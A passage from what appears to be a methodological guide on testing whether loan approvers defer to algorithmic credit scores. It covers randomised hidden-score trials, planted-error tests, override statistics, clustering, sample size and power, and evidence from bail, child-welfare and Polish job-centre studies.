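Most such trials rely on the assumption that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the decision in the next. Raji and Liu doubt this, because people like to be consistent. An approver who sees scores for only half of the applicants may ignore them to treat everyone alike. Or the approver may learn from those scores what lowers a score, and judge the other applicants accordingly. Both habits shrink the difference between decisions made with and without the score. The judge in the early Dane County data saw cases with and without scores.

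The set-up of a trial could also change how readily people follow the model. Raji and Liu propose three ways this might happen:

- People follow the recommendation more readily the more often they see one.
- They follow it less readily if the model flags more cases than they can handle.
- They follow it less readily after seeing it make mistakes.

These models are based on earlier psychological research, not on measurements of approvers. Still, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases may well understate how much approvers defer to it when they always see it. A lender can check this by showing the score to some approvers in 20% of cases and to others in 80%. The check needs a fair number of approvers, since they differ from one another regardless of how often they see the score.

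The effect may also change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which recommends designs for these trials, records whether past studies took steps to measure changes over repeated decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges used risk scores less as time went on, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). A trial in the first month after a launch could therefore give a poor estimate of the effect in the second year.

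If the software randomised each application separately, an approver might remember last month's score for a returning applicant whose score is now hidden. The Utah trial kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest, and the Colorado trial did the same for each household. A lender should likewise randomise by applicant.

Finally, the lender has to make sure that approvers can't infer the hidden scores. If the software sorts the queue by risk, for example, an approver can guess the score from an application's position. Anyone who later judges the results also shouldn't know which scores were hidden. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which every candidate took an AI interview but only some recruiters saw the report on it. The managers who interviewed candidates afterwards didn't know what the researchers had randomised, so their opinions couldn't be biased by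 knowing it.

### Two sound scores for the same applicant

A hidden-score trial compares decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. To learn what approvers would do with a different score, a lender could display scores that are worse than applicants deserve, but Lee and colleagues consider this ethically impermissible because it would knowingly disadvantage real people. They suggest instead using two models that are equally accurate overall and choosing at random which model's score to display. The models can still disagree about individuals, so researchers can see how approvers respond to different scores without giving anyone a score from a model known to be inferior.

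The researchers tried this at a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For these applicants, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is too small an effect to distinguish from zero.

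Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores were a meaningful input. But the models were trained on the university's own past decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if the officers had never looked at the scores.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only around 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a higher score could have raised an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter. The university also used no cut-off and offered the score mainly as a guide to which applications to read first, so approvers who see "refuse" on the screen may respond more strongly than the university's readers did.

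A lender could run the same test when it replaces a model. For a few weeks, it would score every application with both versions and show approvers one of the two scores at random. The informative cases are the applications that one version recommends approving and the other recommends refusing. The test is fair to applicants only while the lender has no good reason to think either version is worse. If the new version has already proved more accurate, some applicants would be given the old score just for the experiment.

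Several of these papers appeared in 2025 and 2026, but the decisions they study are older. Kentucky's date from 2011 to 2013, Allegheny County's from 2015 to 2017 and Dane County's from 2017 to 2019, while the Colorado and admissions experiments had ended by 2022. In every study, people saw a number, a label or a brief recommendation. An approver who reads a fluent written case for refusing an applicant might be easier to persuade, but these results can't show whether that is true.

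### Deciding without the score

A lender can also collect two decisions on the same file, one made with the score visible and one without. The simplest way is to ask the approver to decide before seeing the score and again afterwards. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment like this, in which workers classified an image, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final choice. For application 1047, approver 7 would enter a provisional decision, see the score of 641, and then confirm or change the decision.

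Asking approvers to enter a provisional decision before they see the score identifies the individual decisions that changed, which a hidden-score trial cannot do. But approvers who have to commit themselves first may read the file more carefully than usual, and may then be reluctant to back down. Both effects make them look more independent than they are in normal work, when the score is on the screen from the start. Rare switching is therefore only weak evidence against influence, though frequent switching is good evidence for it. Some approvers may also enter any provisional decision just to reveal the score, so the auditor should check how long they spent on the file beforehand.

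To avoid interfering with the first approver, the lender can have a colleague decide the same file without seeing the score or the first decision. Since two approvers will sometimes disagree regardless of the score, the lender should choose at random which of them sees the score. If the score has no influence, then when they disagree, each is equally likely to have matched the recommendation.

Suppose pairs of approvers, with only one in each pair seeing the score, decide 200 files and disagree about 20 of them. In 18 of the 20, the approver who saw the score matched the recommendation. If seeing the score had no effect, a split at least that lopsided in this direction would occur about once in 5,000 tests. Seeing the score raised agreement with the recommendation by (18 − 2) ÷ 200, or 8 points, as in the earlier trial. The 95% interval is slightly narrower than in that trial, at about 4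 to 12 points, because both approvers judged the same applicants.

These applicants are real, so the lender needs a rule for handling disagreements before the test starts. It could send these cases to a senior approver who reads the whole file, and it should do so quickly enough that the test doesn't delay anyone's loan.

### Errors planted on purpose

The designs so far mostly use scores that are roughly right, but it would be more worrying if approvers also followed a score that is badly wrong. An auditor can test this by planting errors. Suppose 60 approvers each receive the same strong file, which resembles application 1047. Half of them, chosen at random, see a score of 641, and the other half see 500, well below the cut-off of 620.

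| Response | Score of 641 | Score of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 29 | 12 |
| Refuse | 1 | 12 |
| Ask someone to check the score | 0 | 6 |

Approvals fall from 97% to 40%, but six approvers queried the score, as a lender would want. The rise in refusals, from 1 in 30 to 12 in 30, is more worrying. It means about 37% of approvers would have turned down a sound applicant because of a wrong score, without querying it.

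De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of wrong scores wouldn't be ethically feasible in child welfare, which is why they studied an accident. A refused loan usually does less harm than a missed case of abuse, but it can still cost someone a home or a business. The test files should therefore not belong to anyone who is waiting for a decision. A lender that plants errors should at least:

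- build the files from invented or long-closed applications and remove anything that identifies a person
- block the files from triggering a letter, a payment or a credit search, and keep them out of the model's training data
- tell approvers that test files will appear, though not which ones, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results
- leave enough evidence in each file for a careful approver to notice the error
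- have someone independent review the plan, including the number of files and the conditions for stopping early.

Testing approvers with false scores can harm real applicants even if none of the test files is theirs. An approver who has just seen two absurd scores may distrust the next one, which could be a correct warning that the applicant can't afford the loan. Raji and Liu describe this loss of trust. The lender can reduce the risk by running the test in a separate session and telling approvers afterwards which scores were false.

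If a lender insists on using live applications, the wrong score should influence only a provisional decision that never takes effect. Another approver, who has the correct score and hasn't seen the provisional decision, should make the real one without delay. The same safeguards should apply when the error favours the applicant, because a loan granted on a false score can leave someone with debt they can't repay.

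Keeping real applicants out makes the test less realistic. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that call workers may behave differently with hypothetical calls than with a real allegation of abuse. Approvers may skim a file if they know that nobody's loan is at stake, or check every figure twice if they suspect a trick. Mixing test files into the normal queue reduces both problems, but the lender must be certain that its software will stop every test file before a contract goes out.

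## How many cases and overrides the test needs

A lender that can't experiment on its approvers has only its log, and a log with thousands of decisions may contain few that are useful for the test. In the running example, only 64 of each office's 4,000 decisions were overrides. The score already predicts the other 3,936, so an attribute can improve the predictions mainly by helping to identify those 64.

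### Intervals for rare overrides

An override rate of 64 in 4,000 is 1.6%, but another 4,000 cases from the same approvers would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty and works better with small counts than the usual "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors". If p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

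For either office, this gives an interval of 1.3% to 2.0%. If the 64 overrides had come from 40,000 cases, the rate would be 0.16% and the interval 0.13% to 0.20%. That interval is just as wide relative to the rate, so ten times as many agreements would have added almost no relative precision.

Intervals for smaller groups are much wider. Of the 80 recommended refusals with a late document, Office A's approvers overrode 18 (22.5%, interval 15% to 33%) and Office B's overrode 2 (2.5%, interval 0.7% to 8.7%). The offices clearly differ, but Office B's true rate could be more than three times the observed rate.

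If an approver has never overridden the score, the usual confidence interval for the override rate has zero width, as if the approver never would. The rule of three gives a better upper limit. If the true override rate is r, the chance of seeing no overrides in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3% after 100 cases with no overrides, or about 0.6% after 500.

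### When the absence of overrides is evidence

To interpret a run of cases without overrides, the auditor needs to know how often an attentive approver would have overridden the score. Suppose an attentive approver would override 1% of these cases, and an inattentive one would override 0.1% by clicking the wrong button.

| Cases | Chance of no overrides, attentive approver | Chance of no overrides, inattentive approver | Ratio |
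|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 74% | 15 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 92 |

If attentive approvers override the model in 1% of cases, more than a third of them would have no overrides after 100 cases, so that record is weak evidence of inattention. At that rate, no overrides in 500 cases would be strong evidence. A lender could estimate the rate by asking colleagues to decide a sample of the approver's cases without seeing the score, although some of their disagreements with the model would be mistakes.

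The estimated override rate also has to fit the cases each approver handles. Suppose attentive approvers override 1% of cases on average, but half of them handle easy applications and override 0.2%, while the other half override 1.8%. A randomly chosen attentive approver then has an 18% chance of making no overrides in 500 cases, compared with 0.7% if every approver overrode 1%. Nearly all of those with no overrides would be handling easy applications.

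### Eight approvers are not 4,000 independent cases

The intervals above treat every decision as independent, but decisions by the same approver tend to be alike because some people override more readily than others. The within-cluster correlation measures this similarity, treating each approver's cases as a cluster. It is roughly the share of the variation in overrides that comes from differences between approvers.

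The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the useful sample size. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases each approver decides and ρ is the correlation. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* recommends this formula for planning studies. If eight approvers decide 500 cases each and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95. The 4,000 cases then give about as much information as 154 independent ones, and the interval for an override rate of 1.6% widens to between 0.5% and 5%.

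Doubling each approver's cases to 1,000 would raise the effective sample size only from 154 to 157. Spreading the original 4,000 cases over 16 approvers would raise it to 297. A lender therefore gains far more by adding approvers than by waiting for the same ones to decide more cases.

A correlation of 0.05 is large for events this rare. It would arise if one approver made 45 of the 64 overrides and the other seven made 19 between them. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends planning with this correlation for yes-or-no outcomes unless the proportion is very small, as the proportion of overrides is here. Listing each approver's override rate is therefore safer than borrowing a correlation from another field.

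The auditor needs the wider interval to generalise to other approvers, but the narrower one is adequate for describing how these eight decided last year's cases.

A highly significant result can stop being significant once the analysis accounts for clustering. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 38 hospitals treated 22,473 heart patients either as usual or with the help of a risk score. With the score, 77.3% of patients received the recommended care, compared with 75.3% without it. A test that ignored which hospital treated each patient would have given a p-value below 0.001, but the correct analysis gave 0.56.

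Comparing cases within each approver's own workload removes differences in how readily approvers override. It doesn't remove all the dependence between one approver's cases, because approvers may differ in how strongly they react to a late document. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that even very small correlations can matter when clusters (here, approvers) are large, and that the standard corrections often understate the uncertainty when clusters are few. Billot and colleagues place this risk at fewer than about 30 clusters and suggest analysing one summary figure per cluster when there are very few. With eight approvers, the auditor could calculate how much a late document changes each person's override rate, then test whether the average of the eight changes is zero.

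*Cluster-Robust Inference* also recommends repeating the analysis with each cluster, here each approver, left out in turn. If one approver made 45 of the 64 overrides, leaving that person out would cut the override rate from 1.6% to 0.5%, showing the auditor that the overall rate mostly reflects one person's overrides.

### More attributes than the overrides can support

A model with too many attributes will fit coincidences in the log, as an unpruned decision tree does. An old rule of thumb requires at least ten events per predictor, where an event is a case with the rarer outcome. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule simplistic but still a common reference for judging feasibility.

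In Offices A and B, the auditor should count the 64 overrides as the events, because the score explains most of the refusals. Under the rule, 64 events allow six attributes, whereas counting all 816 refusals in each office would allow 81.

The auditor should also count every attribute tried, including those left out of the final model. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of children with appendicitis, used three predictors for 27 events, or nine events per predictor. But the researchers had chosen one of the three from four candidates after looking at the same data, so they counted all four. That made six predictors, or 4.5 events per predictor.

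Newer guidance also takes account of how well the attributes predict. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, examine a widely used formula:

n = k ÷ ((t − 1) × ln(1 − q/t))

Here n is the number of cases needed and k is the number of predictors. The target t, usually 0.9, limits overfitting. A value of 1 means the model's predictions are as spread out as they should be, and lower values mean they are too extreme. q is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of the model's strength. An auditor can calculate it as 1 − 2^(−2g), where g is the number of bits by which the predictors reduce the log loss.

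In Office A, late documents reduce the log loss by 0.029 bits, so q is about 0.04. The formula then requires 220 cases per predictor, or 2,200 for ten. If the attributes together predicted overrides more weakly, with a q of 0.01, ten predictors would need almost 9,000 cases. The rule of ten gives 6,250 cases for both values of q.

The formula gives too few cases when a model separates the outcomes very well. The c-statistic measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen non-event. Pavlou and colleagues found that the sample size from the formula had to be increased by at least 50% at a c-statistic of 0.85 and by at least 100% at 0.90. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall. With ten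 predictors, an event rate of 10% and a c-statistic of 0.90, the formula gave 366 cases, but 693 were needed in the simulations. With 366 cases, 35% of the fitted models showed warning signs such as predicted probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1.

In a test of approvers, the recommendation alone predicts the decision with a c-statistic of about 0.97, which is beyond the range that either group tested, so the auditor shouldn't use the formula for a model of the decision itself. The formula is more suitable for a model of whether the approver overrides the score, for which late documents in Office A give a c-statistic of about 0.83, but even there the auditor should allow for extra cases.

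A sample size that produces an acceptable model on average can still produce a poor one from the single log an auditor has. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, therefore propose choosing a size that gives a high probability, such as 80%, of an acceptable model. The required size also varies widely with the method used to calculate it. For one medical example with ten predictors, Shamsutdinova and colleagues obtained sizes from 200 to 6,000 for ordinary logistic regression. Two simulation packages with the same target gave 940 and 3,510. Machine learning methods needed 5 to 10 times as much data on average. Even the newest tools don't readily handle clustered data.

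Methods that penalise complicated models reduce overfitting but can't make up for having too few overrides. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* used such a method with 50 candidate predictors and 500 patients, although the sample-size formula required about 1,540. The researchers acknowledge that the method did not eliminate the uncertainty caused by the small sample.

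### Leaves that are too large and tests that are too many

One way to limit overfitting in a decision tree is to set a minimum number of cases per leaf. If the minimum is 100, the tree can't put Office A's 80 recommended refusals with a late document in a separate leaf, even though approvers overrode 22.5% of them. If the minimum is 5, the tree may create a leaf for five applicants from the same street, two of whom happened to get an override.

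Mannhardt and colleagues chose the lowest minimum leaf size in their experiments so that no rule had more than seven conditions, because they considered longer rules unreadable. That is sensible for describing a process, but it doesn't ensure that rare overrides can have their own leaf. They leave very unequal branches to future work. An auditor could instead set the minimum just below the size of the smallest group that matters, and check any leaf with many overrides on cases that weren't used to build the tree.

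Testing many attributes separately creates a similar problem. If none of 40 attributes matters and the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level. A simple remedy is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00125 here. Office A's p-value of 0.0001 for late documents is well below that.

To reach the threshold for 40 tests, the auditor needs at least 799 shuffles, and preferably several thousand. With 499 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/500, or 0.002, which is too large for any attribute to pass, however strong its influence.

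Each approver an auditor checks also counts as a separate test. If eight attentive approvers each decide 300 cases and would override 1% of them, each has a 4.9% chance of making no overrides, but there is a 33% chance that at least one of the eight makes none. An auditor who picks out that person and reports the 4.9% figure will make an ordinary coincidence look suspicious.

### Showing that an influence is small

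A test that finds no influence may have had too few informative cases. For emergency physicians, the p-value fell from 0.061 with 100 pairs of patients to 0.003 with 250. In the hospital trial that Billot and colleagues describe, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.70 to 1.92. The risk score could have reduced the odds of recommended care by 30% or almost doubled them, so the p-value of 0.56 was not evidence that the score had no effect.

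To support the claim that approvers merely follow the score, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which looks for evidence that an influence is too small to matter:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a margin, the largest influence that would be negligible.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the influence. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.
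3. Conclude that the influence is negligible only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

Suppose the lender chooses a margin of two percentage points for late documents. In Office B, approvers overrode 6 of the 400 cases with a late document and 58 of the other 3,600, a difference in override rates of −0.1 points. The 90% interval, calculated by a method suited to small counts, runs from about −0.9 to 1.3 points. This is within the margin, so the auditor can conclude that late documents had a negligible influence, by the lender's definition, on overrides in Office B.

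The auditor could not have reached this conclusion at an office with a quarter of the cases. If its approvers had overridden 2 of 100 cases with a late document and 14 of the other 900, the interval would run from −1.1 to 4.3 points, which is too wide to show whether a late document influenced their overrides.

A two-point margin is wide, because a rise of that size would more than double Office B's override rate. If the lender chose 0.8 points instead, Office B's result would be inconclusive. Even if late documents had no influence, the auditor would need about 23,000 cases for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that smaller margin.

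Late documents are also only one attribute. To support sufficiency as a whole, the auditor should set a margin for how much the full model may improve the log loss and check that the upper end of the interval for that improvement falls below it. This result is convincing only if the full model could have detected an influence. The auditor can test this by planting one in a copy of the table, for example by changing some decisions so that approvers override more often for applicants with new bank accounts. If the full model misses the planted influence, its failure to detect a real one is only weak evidence that none exists.

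### A power simulation

Power is the chance that a test will detect an influence of a given size. An auditor can estimate it before starting by simulating many logs in which the influence exists and counting how often the test detects it. The Python program below does this for the influence of late documents on overrides. In the simulated logs, a tenth of cases have a late document, which doubles the override rate from 1.5% to 3%.

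```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import hypergeom

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def power(n, late_rate, other_rate, share=0.1, runs=10000):
    late = round(n * share)
    a = rng.binomial(late, late_rate, runs)       # overrides, late document
    b = rng.binomial(n - late, other_rate, runs)  # overrides, no late document
    p = hypergeom.sf(a - 1, n, a + b, late)       # one-sided p-value
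    return np.mean(p <= 0.05)

for n in (1000, 2000, 4000, 8000):
    print(n, power(n, 0.03, 0.015))
```

The p-value is the one that the auditor would get from an unlimited number of shuffles within a single score band. The results should be close to these:

| Cases | Expected overrides | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 19% |
| 2,000 | 33 | 34% |
| 4,000 | 66 | 58% |
| 8,000 | 132 | 84% |

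With 4,000 cases, the test would miss a doubling of the override rate about four times in ten. Far fewer cases are enough to detect an influence as strong as the one in Office A, where the rates are 12% and 0.44%. With 250 cases, the test would detect it about 75% of the time (`power(250, 0.12, 0.0044)`), although such a log would contain only about four overrides.

The auditor should also run the program with equal rates, such as power(4000, 0.016, 0.016). The program then returns the share of false findings, which should not exceed 5% by more than small random variation. Replacing 0.05 in the program with 0.00125 shows how much testing 40 attributes reduces power.

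This program treats cases as independent. To add clustering by approver, the auditor can draw a separate override rate for each one. The command rng.beta(0.304, 18.696, 8) draws eight rates from a distribution with a mean of 1.6% and a within-approver correlation of 0.05. If the simulated lender also sends most late documents to a few of those approvers, a test that ignores who decided each case will produce too many false findings.

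### What to do when overrides are scarce

Pooling several offices or years adds overrides quickly, but the result may not describe any of them. Together, Offices A and B overrode 54 of 800 cases with a late document (6.8%) and 74 of the other 7,200 (1.0%). The influence comes entirely from Office A, but the pooled rates make it look strong across the lender. An auditor who pools should keep the office and approver in the table and check whether the influence appears in each.

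Waiting avoids mixing offices, but it helps little if the same few people make all the decisions. The lender may also replace the model or move the cut-off in the meantime. Waiting is most useful when the auditor needs later outcomes or when new approvers are about to start.

Sampling near the cut-off helps when someone has to read files by hand, for instance to record what applicants said on the phone. If approvers override 8% of cases close to the cut-off, 800 of those files will contain about 64 overrides, compared with 13 in 800 files chosen at random. However, the findings will apply only to borderline applicants. To cover the full range of scores in an office with 64 overrides, the auditor could read all of them and four agreements with similar scores for each, or 320 files in total. When an influence is weak, four matched agreements per override give about 80% of the information that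 an unlimited number would. This sample can't give the override rate directly, because the auditor set the ratio of agreements to overrides.

A hidden-score trial doesn't have to wait for overrides of displayed scores, because it also uses the disagreements that occur when approvers can't see the score. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in agreement from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level, each group needs about

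7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

applications. If showing the score raised agreement from 84% to 98.4%, about 60 applications per group would be enough. A rise from 96% to 98.4% would need about 740 per group. Even that is less than half of one office's 4,000 cases, and the result would be evidence about deference.

These figures assume that the software can randomise whether the score is shown for each application. If it can only turn the score on or off for a whole approver, each person could work for one period with scores and another without, in random order. Billot and colleagues call this a cluster crossover trial. Comparing approvers with themselves recovers some of the information lost to clustering. The design is valid only if the effect of the first period doesn't carry over into the second, as it would if approvers kept applying what they had learned from the scores.

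## Checking the result against how approvers worked

Office B's approvers overrode 64 recommendations, and late documents don't help predict which ones. From that result alone, an auditor can't tell whether the approvers read the files and usually agreed with the model, or barely looked at them. The lender's software may hold other evidence, such as how long each decision took and which documents the approver opened. Such evidence can confirm or overturn the statistical result, but it is easy to misread.

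### Time between opening and deciding

Approver 7 opened application 1047 at 10:05 and approved it at 10:09. Four minutes is long enough to read a short file, but the approver could also have spent it talking to a colleague. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read 30 pages in ten seconds, but they may also mean the case was easy. If the first page shows that an applicant owes five times their annual income, a careful approver may refuse within seconds, with or without a score.

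Recorded times can also be wrong. An approver who opens a file before lunch and decides on it afterwards will seem to have studied it for an hour. The median is less sensitive to such cases than the mean, but the auditor should still ask approvers how they work.

The auditor can learn more by checking whether the time varies with the amount of material. Suppose one office has a median of two minutes for files under ten pages and seven minutes for files over 30, while another has a median of 40 seconds for both. The second office's approvers are probably not reading the longer files. The auditor should make this comparison among cases with similar scores. If overrides require a form, the measurement should stop when the approver first clicks "approve" or "refuse". Otherwise, the time spent on the form will make overrides look more carefully considered than they were.

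An approver's workload puts an upper limit on their average review time. This limit can be calculated without knowing when they opened each file. An approver who decides 150 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day can spend an average of at most three minutes on each.

### Documents the approver opened

Viewing records can help explain why Office B's approvers overrode the model no more often when a late document had arrived. If they opened the late document in only 30 of the 400 cases, they decided the rest without seeing it. If they opened it in 370, they may have read it and concluded that it changed nothing, or closed it unread.

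The same records could overturn the statistical result for Office A. Its approvers overrode the model in 48 cases with a late document, which suggests that the documents influenced them. But if the approvers had opened the document before deciding in only 10 of those cases, something else must explain most of the overrides, perhaps phone calls from the applicants who sent the documents.

An unopened file is stronger evidence than an opened one, but neither is conclusive. The approver may have read the file on paper or relied on a colleague's summary. Some software opens every document automatically, which makes the viewing record useless. The auditor should also split the figures by recommendation, since hiring managers in the UK regulator's recruitment study seemed to skip the answers of low-scoring candidates.

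### Written reasons

A good written reason, unlike "good customer", contains something the auditor can verify. If an approver grants a loan against the recommendation because the applicant has a new job, there should be a payslip or a note of a phone call.

People can also write a reason after making up their minds, and that reason may not be what persuaded them. A lender that asks for reasons only when approvers override the score could have them explain a random sample of the decisions that agreed with it, on the day they make them. Some will repeat the factors the screen listed beside the score, so the most useful answers mention something the screen didn't show.

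### What an override costs

Agreeing with the model often takes one click, while overriding it may require a form, a supervisor's consent or an awkward conversation. Allegheny County, for example, required a supervisor's approval to leave its highest-risk reports uninvestigated. An approver who mildly disagrees with the model may decide that overriding it isn't worth the trouble.

Bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city give a rough comparison. A pretrial officer there prepares a risk report for the judge, and can depart from the algorithm's recommendation only in certain situations and with a supervisor's approval. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that officers generally follow the recommendation. Judges are free to depart from it, and do so in 18% of cases. The two jobs differ in other ways, so the approval rule may explain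 only part of the gap.

When overriding a score is difficult, approvers may be suppressing disagreement, or they may rarely disagree. The lender can test this by making overrides easier. If it stops requiring a supervisor's consent in Office B, for example, and the override rate rises from 1.6% to 4%, approvers had probably been keeping quiet in about 2.4% of cases. But some of the new overrides may be careless ones that the old rule would have prevented, so the lender should also compare how the loans turn out.

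### Following a score without believing it

Fear can discourage approvers from overriding a score, just as a form can. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, warns that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this fear mathematically. An algorithm recommends either a safe action or a risky one, and a person then chooses between them. For a lender, refusing is safe and approving is risky. The person suffers an extra loss if they go against the recommendation and turn out to be wrong. The version below uses invented losses and applies the extra loss only to approvals.

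| Approver's decision | Cost if the applicant would repay | Cost if the applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |
| Approve, as recommended | 0 | 4 |
| Approve, against a recommendation to refuse | 0 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The lender loses 4 on any default. The extra 5 falls on the approver, who may face an audit or a reprimand. Let p stand for the approver's estimate of the probability of default after seeing the recommendation. Approving has a lower expected loss than refusing when 4p < 1 − p, or p < 20%. If the recommendation is to refuse, the extra 5 changes the condition to 9p < 1 − p, or p < 10%. An approver who then puts the risk at 15% refuses the applicant, even though they think the lender should make the loan.

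McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the effect with an example. The human has a private signal H and the machine has a private signal M, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The outcome is bad if H + M is at least 1. The machine recommends the safe action when M is above 0.5, and the human sees H and the recommendation but not M. After a safe recommendation, the probability of a bad outcome is 2H if H is at most 0.5.

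With the costs in the table, an approver who faces no extra cost overrides a recommended refusal when 2H is below 20%, which happens in 10% of recommended refusals. The extra cost halves this to 5%, even though the approver knows no less and trusts the model no more than before. Of the applicants who lose their loans as a result, 85% would have repaid.

The overrides that remain also look better. The extra cost lowers the average default rate on loans granted against a recommendation from 10% to 5%. McLaughlin and Spiess show that as this cost grows, people override only when they are almost certain. An auditor who finds a few overrides with excellent outcomes may therefore be seeing approvers who are afraid to override rather than a healthy review. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that giving a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none. One remedy they propose is to withhold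 the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain.

This is a theory of how people might behave, but some evidence supports it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. It seems unlikely that the judges trusted the algorithm more for only a few weeks. A lender's auditor could look for a similar pattern around an internal inspection or a large, embarrassing default.

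A trial that hides the model's scores from approvers would detect deference among people who are afraid to disagree with the model, but it couldn't show whether they deferred out of fear or trust. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers a decision automated in effect if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. An approver who defers out of fear may instead have reached a different view and then abandoned it. Notes, or provisional decisions that no manager sees, can reveal that earlier view.

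### Judges who did better than the algorithm

An office's average can also hide the difference between approvers who override well and those who override badly. Angelova and colleagues looked for such differences among 62 judges, who decided 37,855 bail cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

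Like refused loan applicants, detained defendants have no later outcome. A simple comparison of misconduct rates would also confuse skill with strictness, since a judge may override the algorithm only because they want to release fewer people. The researchers dealt with both problems by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

1. For a given risk score, take only the defendants at or below it. Plot each judge's release rate for them against the misconduct rate among those the judge released.
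2. Extend a line through these points to a release rate of 100%. Court shifts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the end of the line estimates how much misconduct there would have been if all these defendants had gone free.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores, to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at that judge's own release rate.

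For example, the algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and those defendants had a misconduct rate of 13.8% in step 2. If a judge also released about 80%, and 17% of those released missed court or were arrested again, that judge did about three percentage points worse than the algorithm.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

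The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for similar defendants, so an auditor couldn't have used override rates to tell them apart. They seem to have differed in what they knew beyond the recorded data and in how they reacted to irrelevant events. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, but the better judges largely ignored such events.

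These results depend on extending the lines in step 2. If the researchers had allowed for every possibility, from all detained defendants behaving well to all of them behaving badly, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The 90% also has a standard error of six points, so the share who did better might be anywhere from close to zero to a fifth. The judges' only legal aim was to limit misconduct, but a lender may want its approvers to consider other things, such as whether a loan would harm the borrower.

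A lender can look for the same differences on a smaller scale. Suppose ten approvers each grant 20 loans against a recommendation to refuse, and the model predicts 6 defaults in each group of 20. Nine approvers have 7 defaults each and the tenth has 1. The total is 64 defaults against a predicted 60, which makes the overrides look useless overall. The tenth approver may know something valuable, but there is about a 7% chance that at least one approver in ten would do that well by luck. The lender should check that person's next 20 overrides before drawing a conclusion, and it shouldn't set everyone a target for more overrides.

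### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Poland's job centres show how much an override rate can leave out. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how the centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Its output was officially advice to the counsellors, but the profile affected what help a person could get. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes.

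In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors did so at least once. Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, and the software warned them that it registered every change. The researchers give this extra work and the possibility of ministerial checks as one reason changes were so rare.

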